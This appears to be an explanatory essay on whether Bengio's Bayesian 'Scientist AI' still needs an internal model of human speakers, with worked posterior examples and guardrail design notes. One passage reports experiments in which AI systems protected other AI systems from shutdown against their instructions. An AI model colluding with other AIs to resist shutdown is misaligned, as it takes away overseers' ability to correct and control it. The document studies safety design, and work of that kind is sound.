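# Whether an AI that answers from a Bayesian posterior still has to model human speakers

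## Two ways to answer a question from what people have written

A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of human text, and it first learns to continue a text as a person would. Some researchers want to build question-answering AI on Bayesian inference instead. Such a system would weigh competing theories of the world against the evidence and report the probability that a statement is true. The best-developed proposal is the Scientist AI of computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the Montreal non-profit he founded in June 2025. Its supporters hope that this way of computing answers will make the AI honest, without human motives to distort what it reports.

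Both kinds of system would still learn mostly from what people have written. People repeat each other's errors, and some people lie. A Bayesian system may not be able to learn from such a record without imitating people internally.

### The same question under each design

One example is the question of whether a person on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye. They could not, although many people think they could. A healthy eye can separate details about one arcminute apart, which is more than 100 kilometres at the Moon's distance of some 384,000 kilometres, and the Wall is a few metres wide.

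Next-token imitation trains a model to give each possible next token (usually a word or part of a word) the probability with which people would write it. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 60 of every 100 written answers to the question about the Wall begin with "Yes", a perfect imitator gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6.

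That number is the right answer to the question of which word comes next. It will fall after a page from an optics textbook and rise after a page of travel trivia, because different people write those texts. But it never becomes the probability that the Wall is visible. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* makes the same distinction between the chance that a text continues in a certain way and the chance that a claim is true.

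A Bayesian system starts from theories, and here two will do. According to theory V, the Wall is visible from the Moon. According to theory N it is not, and a popular story has spread that it is. Each theory has a *prior*, the probability it gets before any evidence comes in; say one half each. Each theory also gives some probability to the evidence actually observed, D, and this is its *likelihood*. Suppose D contains measurements of human eyesight and of the Moon's distance, together with the sixty yeses and forty noes. Theory V fits the measurements very badly. Say that its likelihood is, all told, a hundredth of N's. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

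P(theory | D) = P(D | theory) × P(theory) / P(D)

What comes out is the *posterior*, the probability of a theory once the evidence has had its say. With these invented numbers it is about 0.01 for V and 0.99 for N. The last step averages over the theories, each weighted by its posterior, and gives the posterior-predictive answer to a question y:

P(y | D) = Σ P(y | theory) × P(theory | D)

If y is "the Wall is visible from the Moon", V gives it probability 1 and N gives it 0, so the answer is 0.01. Averaging seems to add nothing here because each theory makes y either certain or impossible. It matters more for a statement like LawZero's example, "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", because every sensible theory of the weather allows for both rain and no rain. The output in that example is 0.05.

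In this calculation, whether the Wall is visible is a *latent variable*, a quantity that is not recorded in the data and that the system has to infer from what is. Almost everything people would want to ask such a system about is latent in this sense.

The sixty yeses are also still in the calculation, because they are part of D and both theories have to assign them some probability. Theory N gives them some probability only because it includes a claim about people, which is that a popular story has spread among them.

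The figure of 0.6 describes an idealised version of the imitation stage, and no current assistant is a pure imitator. After that stage, developers train their models further by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that human raters approve of and, increasingly, success at tasks, such as writing code that passes its tests. A good assistant asked about the Wall will very likely say no.

Bengio objects to both stages. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, the host Rob Wiblin was surprised that Bengio worried about imitation at all, given how much effort companies put into making their models pursue goals. Bengio cited experiments in which AI systems protected other AI systems from being shut down, against their instructions. Bengio argued that it is hard to see what reward a model would gain by this, whereas protecting others like oneself is very human. This evidence is suggestive at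 best, since nobody has traced the behaviour to its source in the training text. But the worry does explain why a design that promises to do without imitation appeals to Bengio so much.

### The Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) sketched the idea without equations in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their system has a world model that generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. They wanted it to explain human behaviour as a scientist would, rather than imitate it. They suggested using it as a guardrail that estimates the harm a separate AI agent's next action might do and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

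A year later, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) set out mathematically what such a system would have to satisfy. The paper represents the world as an enormous collection of true-or-false variables, each named by a statement in ordinary language, mathematics or code. A theory is a causal model, a program that specifies which other variables each variable depends on and how, with some room for chance. The prior favours theories with short descriptions. Conditioning that prior on a dataset of n records gives the posterior, which the system should report.

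Nobody can compute that posterior exactly, because there are far too many theories, so a neural network, the *Predictor*, learns to approximate it. It takes a statement, with or without some context, and returns a probability. Its training objective falls to zero only when all its answers equal the posterior probabilities. The training must not reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor honest, meaning only that its answers follow from the prior, the theories and the data, and are not chosen for their effects. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, for instance when it has too little data.

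#### Turning text into records

The raw material is much the same text that language models train on, but a step before training, called *contextualization*, turns it into two kinds of record. A *communication act* records that a named source made an utterance, with the venue and date, and leaves open whether the content is true. Even "Hello!" can be recorded this way, as the fact that somebody said it. *Factual syntax* is a separate wording for verified facts, which here means direct measurements, the outputs of programs that somebody has run, and proven statements. It is also used for hypotheses about the world, whose truth the Predictor has to estimate. When there is doubt about a record, it goes in as a communication act, so most ordinary text ends up in that form.

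The step matters because Bayesian inference treats whatever goes into D as certain. If the bare sentence "the Earth is flat" went in, the system could only keep theories on which the Earth is flat, and no number of satellite images could change that. But the system can safely treat it as certain that a particular person wrote the sentence on a particular day, because that happened.

Bengio and colleagues give an example from the Flat Earth Society, whose FAQ includes the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The dataset records that this claim appeared in the Society's FAQ in 2025. The claim itself becomes a latent hypothesis, and they expect its posterior probability to be negligible because it conflicts with most of the other data. The example is well chosen because a person in a closed room could not refute the claim. Standing on a floor that accelerates upward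 at that rate feels the same as standing in gravity. Refuting the claim takes evidence from elsewhere, such as measurements showing that gravity is slightly stronger at the poles than at the equator, a difference that a disc accelerating as one piece could not produce.

The border between the two kinds of record is less clear than the definition suggests. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of factual syntax. That statement is true, but it is inferred from many measurements and is not itself a measurement, a program's output or a proof. LawZero also classes "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as factual. Yet the 2026 paper treats scientific theories that reach the system through publications as communication acts. Somebody will have to decide which well-established results are entered as facts, and the paper leaves some of those decisions to the designers.

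Bengio and colleagues still have to build the contextualization step, which they specify "solely at the level of requirements", without a finished algorithm. They accept that it may let in rare errors, and want the system to respond by being more uncertain or declining to answer. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggested that for a first version, existing language models could label who said what and when, and pick out facts that practically everyone accepts, with some human oversight. Bengio replied that this was exactly the plan. If so, the first Scientist AI will depend partly on models originally trained to imitate human text for its distinction between claims and facts.

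#### The Explainer

The other learned part is the *Explainer*. Given a query, it proposes a few latent statements that might help explain the matter. Only the Predictor assesses whether these statements are true, by giving each a probability. The system can repeat this with several sets of statements and average the results. For a mathematical conjecture, the statements might form a proof sketch, and a good sketch can justify far more confidence than the Predictor's first guess.

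The Explainer is also used during training. Suppose it has to explain the Flat Earth record. It might propose that the Society's members distrust official science, or that the FAQ's writer wanted to account for falling objects without gravity. It must also include the statement that the Earth really is accelerating upward, so that the Predictor has to assign a probability to the claim itself. Bengio and colleagues rely on this rule to train the Predictor on factual syntax in subjects like history or psychology, where the data contain many claims but hardly any verified facts.

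### What LawZero has built so far

As of late 2026 there is no public Scientist AI to test. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the plan was to start with a scrappy system that would probably not meet all the conditions of the mathematics. The full design trains the Predictor from scratch, though Bengio and colleagues would count experiments on fine-tuned language models as evidence for the approach. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's press release for the paper, proposes experiments that would check the paper's assumptions.

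In July, LawZero had about 40 people and had not decided on its eventual product, according to Patriquin (2026) in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. Its immediate goal was a guardrail for other companies' models. Later that month Nvidia donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said would go towards training and evaluating core components of the Scientist AI at scale. In September Canada and Germany announced funding of up to 300 million Canadian dollars, according to LawZero (2026). The first working products should come in 2027, starting with the guardrail, according to Be Giant's November article *How to keep AI in check?*. As of 25 November, LawZero's *Research* page listed papers but no trained Scientist AI and no contextualized dataset, so any claim about how a Scientist AI treats human text is still a claim about a design.

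### The objection

Bengio's own account of the design suggests a possible problem. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he gave the example of many people saying that the Earth is flat. He explained that the system need not believe them, because a better explanation for what they say may be that they belong to a group that holds false beliefs for psychological and cultural reasons. This explanation is sensible, but it is also a theory about people, and the system needs it to get the shape of the Earth right.

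Bengio and colleagues go further and argue that their design keeps all of a language model's abilities. Given the opening of any document, they suggest forming a statement for each possible next token, saying that the document continues with that token. The Predictor's probabilities for these statements are a next-token distribution. They mean this as reassurance about capability, and they have not tested it on a trained system. But if they are right, a good Predictor has everything it needs to imitate people, and anyone can get it to do so by asking the right questions.

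The objection is that most of the evidence is human text, so a system can weigh its theories only if each one includes a *speaker model*, which estimates how likely people are to write a particular text, given the facts, their beliefs and their aims. A speaker model imitates people, so the Bayesian design still uses imitation, but in a different part of the system.

How much that matters depends on how the imitation affects the answers. An error that many people make in their writing may or may not reappear in the system's output. Manipulation is also possible in both directions, since writers may try to mislead the system, and the system could manipulate its readers using what it has learned about people's beliefs and desires.

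## Why learning from text needs a model of the people who wrote it

Laid out in steps, the objection goes like this:

1. Most of the data are utterances, things that people said or wrote.
2. To learn from an utterance by Bayes' rule, a system needs the probability of that utterance under each theory.
3. What people say depends on their beliefs, their aims and their audience as well as on the facts.
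4. So each theory has to include a speaker model.
5. Anything that gives probabilities to text can also generate text, so the system has an imitator of people hidden inside it.

Most of this argument is sound, but its conclusion is ambiguous. "A hidden imitator" could mean several things, and the argument supports only the weakest of them.

### Most of the data are utterances

Bengio and colleagues don't dispute this, since most of their own records would be communication acts. In *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, Wu (2026) calls a model's evidence "report-mediated" when the model knows about outside events only from a text corpus.

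Counting records overstates the point, though, because the dataset will also hold measurements, program outputs and proofs, and one good measurement can outweigh many opinions, as it did for the Great Wall. The need to model speakers depends on whether any such record bears on the question. There are plenty for the melting point of tin, but the only evidence of why a minister resigned may be what people said about it, including the minister's friends, who may be biased.

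### Bayes' rule needs the probability of what people said

Every theory needs a likelihood for the evidence. If the evidence is a remark, that means a probability for the remark.

A theory about wells has to assign probabilities to what villagers say about wells, or nobody can use the villagers' testimony to compare it with rival theories. The obvious default is to give each remark the same probability whatever the facts are, but then the remark cancels out of Bayes' rule and the system learns nothing from it. Even this default is a model of the speakers, because it assumes that what they say doesn't depend on the facts.

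Learning from a thermometer also requires a likelihood, the probability of each reading given the true temperature. This likelihood is much easier to summarise than one for people, because a line in the manual, such as "accurate to half a degree", describes it and it stays the same from one day to the next.

### What people say depends on more than the facts

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gives a simple account of where text comes from. A population contains people with various beliefs and desires. Each person forms an intention to communicate something, given those beliefs and desires, and then puts the intention into words. If people's beliefs also depend partly on the facts, the likelihood of an utterance becomes

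P(utterance | theory) = Σ P(utterance | intention) × P(intention | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires | theory)

where the sum runs over everything the speaker might believe, want and intend. In this chain, the state of the world affects the words only through what the speaker believes and wants. The audience matters too, because an intention to communicate is an intention to get something across to someone. A villager may tell a tourist things about the well that no neighbour needs to hear.

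*AutoToM* (2025) describes software of this kind, which infers people's mental states. In one step, it gives a language model a person's belief, goal and utterance, and has it judge whether the utterance is likely. The prompt includes a rule that when people want to hinder others, their utterance is likely if it differs from what they believe and unlikely if it matches. So the same sentence can be evidence for opposite beliefs, depending on the speaker's goal. The language model that judges the likelihood also first learned by imitating human text.

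Bengio and colleagues rely on much the same picture. They argue that states of the world generally cause human beliefs, so a theory that includes the relevant facts will give a higher probability to what people said than one that treats each utterance as an unexplained event. A single fact, such as a compound having a certain property, can account for statements in many different places. This is a good reason to expect the best theories to include facts. But the argument is about which theories best predict what people say, so it already assumes that theories predict this.

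### One remark about a well

Suppose that a visitor to a village wants to know whether the well is safe to drink from. Call the statement that it is safe X, and give it a prior of 0.5. If the well is safe, 95% of villagers will say so when asked. If it isn't, 60% will still say so, since they have drunk from it all their lives. The visitor asks one villager, who says that the well is safe. The posterior is

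P(X | one assertion) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.5) = 0.475 / 0.775 ≈ 0.61

The visitor can also work out the chance that the next villager will say the same:

0.61 × 0.95 + 0.39 × 0.60 ≈ 0.81

The 0.61 is about the water, while the 0.81 is about villagers and is the target of next-token imitation. Both come from the same speaker model, which here is just two percentages.

Other villages have other habits. In each row below, the prior is 0.5 and the visitor has heard exactly the same remark.

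| Villagers who say "safe" if the well is safe | Villagers who say "safe" if it is not | Probability that the well is safe, after one "safe" | Chance that the next villager says "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 60% | 95% | 0.39 | 0.81 |

In the village with 95% in both columns, perhaps everybody sells the water. Being told there that the well is safe gives a visitor no evidence that it is, even though this is the village where the visitor can be most certain of hearing it again. In the last village, people wish visitors ill, so being told that the well is safe is a reason not to drink. Yet the forecast for the next villager is 0.81, the same as in the village with 95% and 60%. A visitor who could forecast the villagers' answers well might therefore still not know whether to drink.

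The example takes the percentages as known and assumes that villagers answer independently given the state of the well. A real system with many speakers would have to learn how reliable they are. Still, the example shows that the posterior for the well depends on the speaker model, and that changing the model can move the posterior from one side of 0.5 to the other.

### How good the speaker model has to be

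Two percentages are hardly an imitation of a person. If that were all a theory needed, the objection would be true and rather dull.

A system that conditions on a great deal of text will favour theories with detailed speaker models, even if nobody has asked it about speakers. Suppose two theories agree about all the wells in the country, but one has a better account of how villagers talk and gives each record about 7% more probability on average. This is a gain of 0.1 bits per record, where one bit means a doubling of the probability. After 1,000 records, the gain is 100 bits, or a factor of 2 to the power of 100. The prior gives less probability to more complex theories, so if the better account takes 60 more bits to write down, it loses a factor of 2 to the power of 60. The theory with the better account is still favoured by about a trillion to one.

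Limited computing power favors less detailed theories. Bengio and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that drawing predictions from a very detailed theory can take too much computation. The approximations used instead tend to underestimate how well the theory fits, which lowers its posterior. Their example is quantum physics, which covers large molecules in principle, though in practice chemistry is used for them. A theory of speakers would presumably settle at a similar level of detail, something like a workable psychology of who says what and why, which is still much more detailed than two percentages.

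What the AI has to model also depends on the format of the records. To learn from a record stating only that a villager called the well safe, it needs a model of what people assert. It also needs a model of how people phrase their assertions if the record includes the exact words. Bengio and colleagues say that contextualization adds information to the text and removes none, so their records keep the exact words and require both models.

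### A network that only outputs posteriors

One possible reply is that the Scientist AI may not need a speaker model. Its neural network learns to output the posterior directly instead of working through Bayes' rule step by step, so perhaps it never computes a likelihood.

For their 2025 design, Bengio and colleagues propose training the network to match the prior times the likelihood, which is proportional to the posterior. They add that, in practice, the inference machine itself may be used to estimate the likelihood of the data under each theory. The network that answers the questions would then also estimate how probable people's utterances are.

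The 2026 paper allows any training objective whose unique minimum is the posterior, but this doesn't help the reply much. The correct output is 0.61 for a village where the villagers' habits are 95% and 60%, and 0.50 for one where both are 95%. A network that gives the correct output for both villages has learned something about the villagers, whether or not an engineer can find where it is stored.

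The reply is partly right, however. Odds of 0.61 to 0.39 are about 1.58 to 1, which is 95% divided by 60%. If the villagers spoke less often and the percentages were 9.5% and 6%, the posterior would be the same. So a system that answers only questions about the well needs an estimate of how much more likely the remark is if the well is safe than if it isn't, but not of how likely the remark is in either case. Spam filters work in roughly this way, and can tell junk from ordinary mail without being able to write either. For a system that answers only narrow questions, then, using likelihoods doesn't imply being able to generate text.

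The Scientist AI's Predictor still needs a model of the people who wrote the text it learns from. Its objective reaches zero only if its answers to a very large family of queries all match the posterior, and Bengio and colleagues intend that family to include questions about what people will write. In subjects without direct records, the Predictor also learns about a truth variable mainly by using it to explain what people asserted. It would lose this source of training without a link between whether a claim is true and whether people tend to assert it.

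### Getting text back out of the Predictor

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token, drawing one at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. The Predictor gives probabilities to statements instead, but it can write the same way by using statements about what the next token is. Bengio and colleagues rely on this construction for Claim 4.9, which says that the design keeps a language model's abilities.

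A vocabulary of three words is enough to show how it works. Suppose that villagers know only the words "yes", "no" and "really", and that every answer is two words long. There are nine possible answers. To get the probability that an answer starts with "yes", form the statement

"The answer is 'yes yes', or 'yes no', or 'yes really'."

This is a disjunction, a statement that is true if at least one of its parts is true. It covers all the completions that share the same next word, and the Predictor can assess it like any other statement. If the Predictor gives the three answers probabilities of 0.20, 0.01 and 0.49, the disjunction has a probability of 0.70. Suppose the matching statements for "no" and "really" have probabilities of 0.18 and 0.12. An answer has to start with exactly one of the three words, so 0.70, 0.18 and 0.12 add up to one and form a next-word distribution.

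We now draw a word at random with those probabilities. If it is "yes", the probabilities for the second word are 0.20/0.70, 0.01/0.70 and 0.49/0.70, or about 0.29, 0.01 and 0.70. A second draw will probably make the answer "yes really", which is what a villager would probably say.

With a real vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens and documents of any length, nobody could list every completion, so a short statement such as "the next word is 'yes'" has to replace the list. Asking the Predictor about each token separately would also make generating text slow and compute-intensive. And a trained Predictor's answers won't be perfectly consistent, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, so the probabilities may need rescaling to add up to one. These practical problems don't affect the principle. The larger uncertainty is whether a trained Predictor would estimate these probabilities well enough for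 the imitation to be useful. Bengio and colleagues treat that as a requirement for the engineers to meet.

The claim is in tension with another part of the same paper, where Bengio and colleagues write that their use of latent truth variables avoids optimising the system to reproduce the distribution of human continuations. But if the queries include statements about the next word, a Predictor with zero loss reproduces exactly that distribution when asked for it. The truth variables could still make it possible to ask about the well without asking about the villagers, which would be valuable but is less than the paper claims.

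In 2025 Bengio and colleagues warned that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach a goal and then carrying out the answers. They proposed guarding against this with a second copy of the system that blocks risky outputs. This suggests that they, too, think the system would be able to imitate an agent.

### Imitators have to infer things as well

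If a Bayesian needs a model of speakers to learn about the world, an imitator may also need to learn about the world to predict speakers.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, made an early version of this case. They wanted to explain how GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Shown that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, it continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Xie and colleagues supposed that every document starts with a hidden concept, such as the usual layout of a short biography, and that the concept then generates the words. A model that fits such documents perfectly must predict according to

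P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" uses the formula for a posterior-predictive answer, with concepts in place of theories and an integral in place of the sum. It proves that the model's best guess approaches the optimum as the prompt gets more examples, provided that the right concept is among those considered and differs enough from the others. The proof also assumes a very simple kind of document, produced by chains of hidden states that emit words, so it doesn't cover English prose.

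Andreas tested the idea on an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another, and the rest believed everything in both. Each article listed ten propositions that its single author believed. Andreas trained a small network to predict the next word on 10,000 of these articles, without author labels. After five words, a linear readout of the network's internal state identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. Setting that state to the average for the first group made the network write that group's propositions 89% of the time. So the network had inferred the type of author and used it to predict what came next.

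But the network inferred the author, and nothing in that encyclopedia is true or false. Andreas makes the related point that if the writers have incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect a real language model as a whole to hold a belief about any particular proposition. An imitator has to infer whatever hidden things help it predict text, and these include facts about the world only so far as those facts show up in what people write.

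Before anyone has spoken, the chance that a villager says "safe" is 0.775. After one "safe", it rises to 0.81. In the village where people say "safe" 95% of the time when the well is safe and 60% when it isn't, the forecast rises because the well is now more likely to be safe. A perfect imitator therefore needs something that works like the posterior to get its forecast right. In the hostile village, the forecast rises by the same amount because the well is now *less* likely to be safe. The imitator has to keep track of the well in both villages, but nothing in its task requires it to identify which state of the well is safe.

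More recent experiments suggest that trained networks come close to Bayesian inference, at least on artificial data. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a model trained only on invented languages, with a new one for every sequence. Since no language repeats, the model can predict the next token well only by inferring the language from the tokens so far.

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) compared transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, with a Bayesian predictor. They trained the transformers on sequences from random sources whose settings changed with every sequence. The Bayesian predictor knew the family of sources and the prior, but not the settings, and no predictor can have a lower expected loss on such sequences. In one test, each symbol stood for a pair of values, and the table linking symbols to pairs was secret and changed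 with every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, the Bayesian predictor's loss was 0.038 bits per symbol above that of a predictor told the settings. The excess was 0.040 for transformers with eight layers and longer training. For those with two layers it was 0.134 and 0.143, slightly worse than for a simpler Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs. So a small transformer may miss hidden structure that a larger one finds.

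Feder and Urbanke also tested transformers on sources from outside the training family, by scrambling the symbols of a source whose table had been fixed during training. The Bayesian predictor still treated the symbols as if they had not been scrambled, so part of its excess loss would remain however long the sequence was. In one version of the test, that part was about 2.24 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, the predictor's excess loss was 2.30 bits and the transformer's was 2.31. The transformer had learned to make the same inference as the Bayesian predictor, and it made the same mistake when the assumptions behind that inference were wrong.

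These sources have no beliefs and don't lie, so the results don't show that a language model can identify which of its writers are reliable. They do make it harder to treat imitation and inference as opposites, because imitating text well requires some inference, and a Bayesian also has to do some imitation to learn from text.

### What it means to hide an imitation model

The charge that a Bayesian system "hides an imitation model" could mean that it *contains* one. The argument establishes this for any system that must assign probabilities to what people write, as the Scientist AI is meant to do. This alone is a weak criticism. A detective needs to understand how burglars think, and a weather service that relies on volunteers needs to know which of them round their readings. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about a more alarming case when they write that the posterior "may contain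 latent models of malicious agents without being one".

The charge could also mean that the system spends most of its capacity on imitating people. This is an empirical question, and there is no trained Scientist AI to test. The village example gives some reason to take the charge seriously. The average loss in forecasting a villager's answer is 0.77 bits for someone who doesn't know the state of the well and 0.63 bits for someone who does. Knowing the truth about the well therefore saves only 0.14 bits, and any further improvement has to come from knowing more about the villagers, such as which of them sell water. If ordinary text is like this, a system that has to predict it will improve mostly by modeling speakers better. But the numbers are invented, and the designers could choose to train more heavily on questions about the world. A large speaker model would take a lot of computing resources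 and weaken the claim that the design does without imitation, but it wouldn't make the answers wrong.

In the most serious version, the system answers with its imitation model. Asked whether the well is safe, it would return 0.81, the chance that a villager says so, when its own evidence supports 0.61. The five steps don't imply this. The correct calculation uses the speaker model to reach 0.61, and the system only needs to give 0.81 if asked what a villager would say. But training might teach it to treat the question about the well as a question about villagers. Whether that happens depends on how the system learns what "X is true" means.

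## What each design does with human mistakes

Suppose for now that a Bayesian system learns to answer the question about the well rather than a question about villagers. Its answer can then be very different from that of an imitator that learned from the same people, even though the two make almost the same forecast of what those people will say next.

### 62 villagers out of 100

In the village, 95% of people call the well safe if it is safe, and 60% do so if it isn't. The visitor now asks 100 villagers, and 62 say the well is safe. The other 38 shrug or change the subject.

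An imitator trained on these conversations says "safe" about 62% of the time, because the villagers do. For the posterior, each assertion again multiplies the odds that the well is safe by about 1.58. Each silence multiplies them by 0.05/0.40, which is one eighth. Starting from even odds, the result is

odds = (0.95/0.60)^62 × (0.05/0.40)^38 ≈ e^28.5 × e^−79.0 ≈ e^−50

or roughly one in 10^22. If the well were safe, only about five villagers should have failed to say so, and 38 did. If it is unsafe, the expected number is 40. So a clear majority vouches for the well, and their answers are still overwhelming evidence against it. Even 81 assertions out of 100 would leave odds of about ten to one against.

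The Bayesian system now puts the probability that the well is unsafe close to 100%, but it still predicts a 60% chance that the next villager will call it safe. The imitator's prediction is similar, at 62%, but the two systems give opposite answers about whether the well is safe.

The figure of e^−50 is unreliable. It assumes that the villagers answer independently, but people who copy their neighbours don't provide separate opinions. It also depends heavily on the two percentages. If only 65% of villagers would vouch for a safe well, the same 62 assertions and 38 silences would give odds of about 0.9, which is almost no evidence either way.

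### Slips, misconceptions, motivated falsehoods and silence

The village example combines every kind of mistake into a single figure, 60%. Real text contains at least four kinds: random slips, misconceptions many people share, falsehoods that suit the speaker, and omissions of things nobody bothers to write down.

Slips vary from writer to writer, so one may misremember a date as 1912 and another as 1921. An imitator that draws its answers from the probabilities it has learned will make such slips about as often as people do. But each particular slip is rare, so most of them disappear if the system gives the most probable answer instead. Lowering a setting called the *temperature* moves the system in that direction by exaggerating the differences between probabilities before it draws an answer.

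In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved that an imitator that samples directly from its learned probabilities can't outperform the best of the experts it learned from, provided that every expert is equally likely to have answered any given question. Without that condition, they suggest, a Bayesian weighting of the experts might outperform the best one. At low temperature, the imitator in effect takes a majority vote, which can outperform every individual expert. They tested this by training small models on online chess games by players rated below a cap. With caps of 1000 and 1300 and a temperature close to zero, the models played at a level of about 1500. A model with a cap of 1500 did not outplay the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suspect that stronger players make less varied mistakes, so a vote cancels fewer of them.

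A vote makes a mistake more frequent when most people share it. If 62% of the villagers give the same wrong answer and the other 38% all give one other answer, an imitator at a temperature of 0.1 gives the majority's answer more than 99% of the time.

Training seems to treat random errors differently from errors that follow a single rule. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The score was the correct solution's share of the total probability the model gave to it and to every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. A model that only matched the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters scored 59%. With errors that all followed one false rule,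 models of four sizes scored between 43.5% and 48.8%, falling short of 50% because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. When wrong solutions following one rule made up 60% of the text, the models favoured the wrong solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% of the text they favoured it in 90%.

These were small models doing school maths, and the pattern had exceptions. On the same main dataset, models below 86 million parameters showed no preference for the truth even against random errors, and models showed some preference for the correct answers over one false rule that was constructed differently. Still, the results fit the chess experiment. Imitation can filter out some errors that vary from person to person, but a model tends to learn an error that many people make in the same way.

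A speaker model also treats slips and misconceptions differently, but it does so through explicit error rates. Suppose that 10% of writers get a date wrong and their errors are spread evenly over ten other years, so each wrong year has a probability of 1%. If two writers independently give the same year, their agreement favours it over any one other year by (0.90/0.01)², or 8,100 to one. With a misconception, most of the errors are the same wrong answer, so agreement on that answer is much weaker evidence. In the village, two assertions favour a safe well by only 2.5 to one.

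When speakers have a motive to say false things, a speaker model also has to include their interests. As in the village where everybody sells the water, a seller's assurance that the well is safe is weak evidence, but a refusal to give one can be strong evidence that it isn't. Suppose a seller calls the well safe 99% of the time when it is safe and 95% of the time when it isn't. If this seller won't call it safe, the odds that it is unsafe rise fivefold. An imitator also learns how sellers talk, and it will produce a sales pitch wherever the context resembles one. Writers who set out to mislead the system itself are harder to handle, because they can adapt to its speaker model.

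Silence is the least visible of the four. Newspapers report plane crashes and ignore ordinary landings, so a flight mentioned in a newspaper is far more likely to have ended badly than a flight picked at random. A perfect imitator of newspapers reproduces those proportions. Where people have written almost nothing, it has to produce text that merely looks right. In an example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), none of three popular language models gave the correct title or year for the dissertation of the computer scientist Adam Kalai. They seem unlikely to have been repeating a popular myth about it. The paper shows that the usual training objectives would lead to errors even if the training text contained none, so an imitator adds its own mistakes to the ones it copies.

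For a Bayesian system, the weight of a silence depends on how likely people would have been to speak. In the village, one silence outweighs four assertions, because people nearly always vouch for a safe well. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where silence means very little. An analyst looks for television interviews with the politician Bernie Sanders by searching the captions for his name. Finding the name is strong evidence of an interview, but its absence is weak evidence either way, because people rarely repeat the name once they have introduced him.

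Silence is hard to handle in the Scientist AI's dataset, which consists of statements that somebody observed to be true. The dataset may record that a villager shrugged, but it won't record every conversation that never took place. Bengio and colleagues' mathematics includes *selection variables*, which represent which statement became each record. A theory can then include a possible explanation of why the dataset contains crashes but not landings. If a fact has left no trace in the records, the posterior should stay close to the prior, and the AI should give an uncertain answer.

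### Learning who is reliable without an answer key

Unlike the visitor with the villagers, a system that learns from the web doesn't know people's error rates in advance, and for most questions it has no verified answers to check people's answers against.

The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the classic solution in 1979, and Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) explain how it works in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*. The method starts from a guess at the right answers, commonly whatever the majority answered. It scores every source against that guess, then estimates the answers again, giving more weight to the sources that scored well. It repeats these two steps until nothing changes. Each round makes the observed answers more probable under the model or leaves their probability unchanged, but a bad first guess may leave the procedure stuck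 at a poor solution.

It is possible to grade people without knowing the answers, and three speakers are enough to show why. The speakers judge a long list of claims, half of them true. Let T be +1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one, and let S_i be +1 if speaker i calls the claim true and −1 if speaker i calls it false. Speaker i is right with probability a_i, whether the claim is true or false. The product S_i × T is +1 when the speaker is right and −1 when the speaker is wrong, so its average is a_i − (1 − a_i) = 2a_i − 1.

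Nobody can observe that product without knowing T. But T × T is always 1, so S_i × S_j equals (S_i × T) × (S_j × T), and the speakers' verdicts are there for anyone to compare. If the speakers make their errors independently, the average of this product is the product of the averages:

E[S_i S_j] = (2a_i − 1)(2a_j − 1)

The left side is how often two speakers agree minus how often they disagree. Suppose that it is 0.48 for the first and second speakers, who therefore agree on 74% of the claims. For the first and third it is 0.32, and for the second and third 0.24. Multiplying the first speaker's two figures and dividing by the remaining one leaves only the first speaker's accuracy:

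(2a_1 − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So 2a_1 − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8, and the first speaker's accuracy is either 0.9 or 0.1. The agreements fit both values equally well. If most speakers are right more than half the time, the first speaker's accuracy is 0.9, and the other two speakers' accuracies are 0.8 and 0.7.

These accuracies can change the verdict on a claim. Suppose the first speaker calls it true and the other two call it false. A majority vote would call it false. The weighted odds are 9 for the first speaker against 4 × 7/3, or about 9.3, for the other two, so the claim is about equally likely to be true or false.

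Parisi and colleagues prove a more general version, in which speakers may be better at recognising true claims than false ones, and true and false claims needn't be equally common. The agreements between speakers are still enough to rank them, but calculating their accuracies also requires knowing what share of the claims is true. Fu and colleagues apply the three-way calculation to many triplets of sources, average the results, and allow sources to abstain. *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery* (2019) estimates each worker's competence from how close that worker's answers are to everyone else's.

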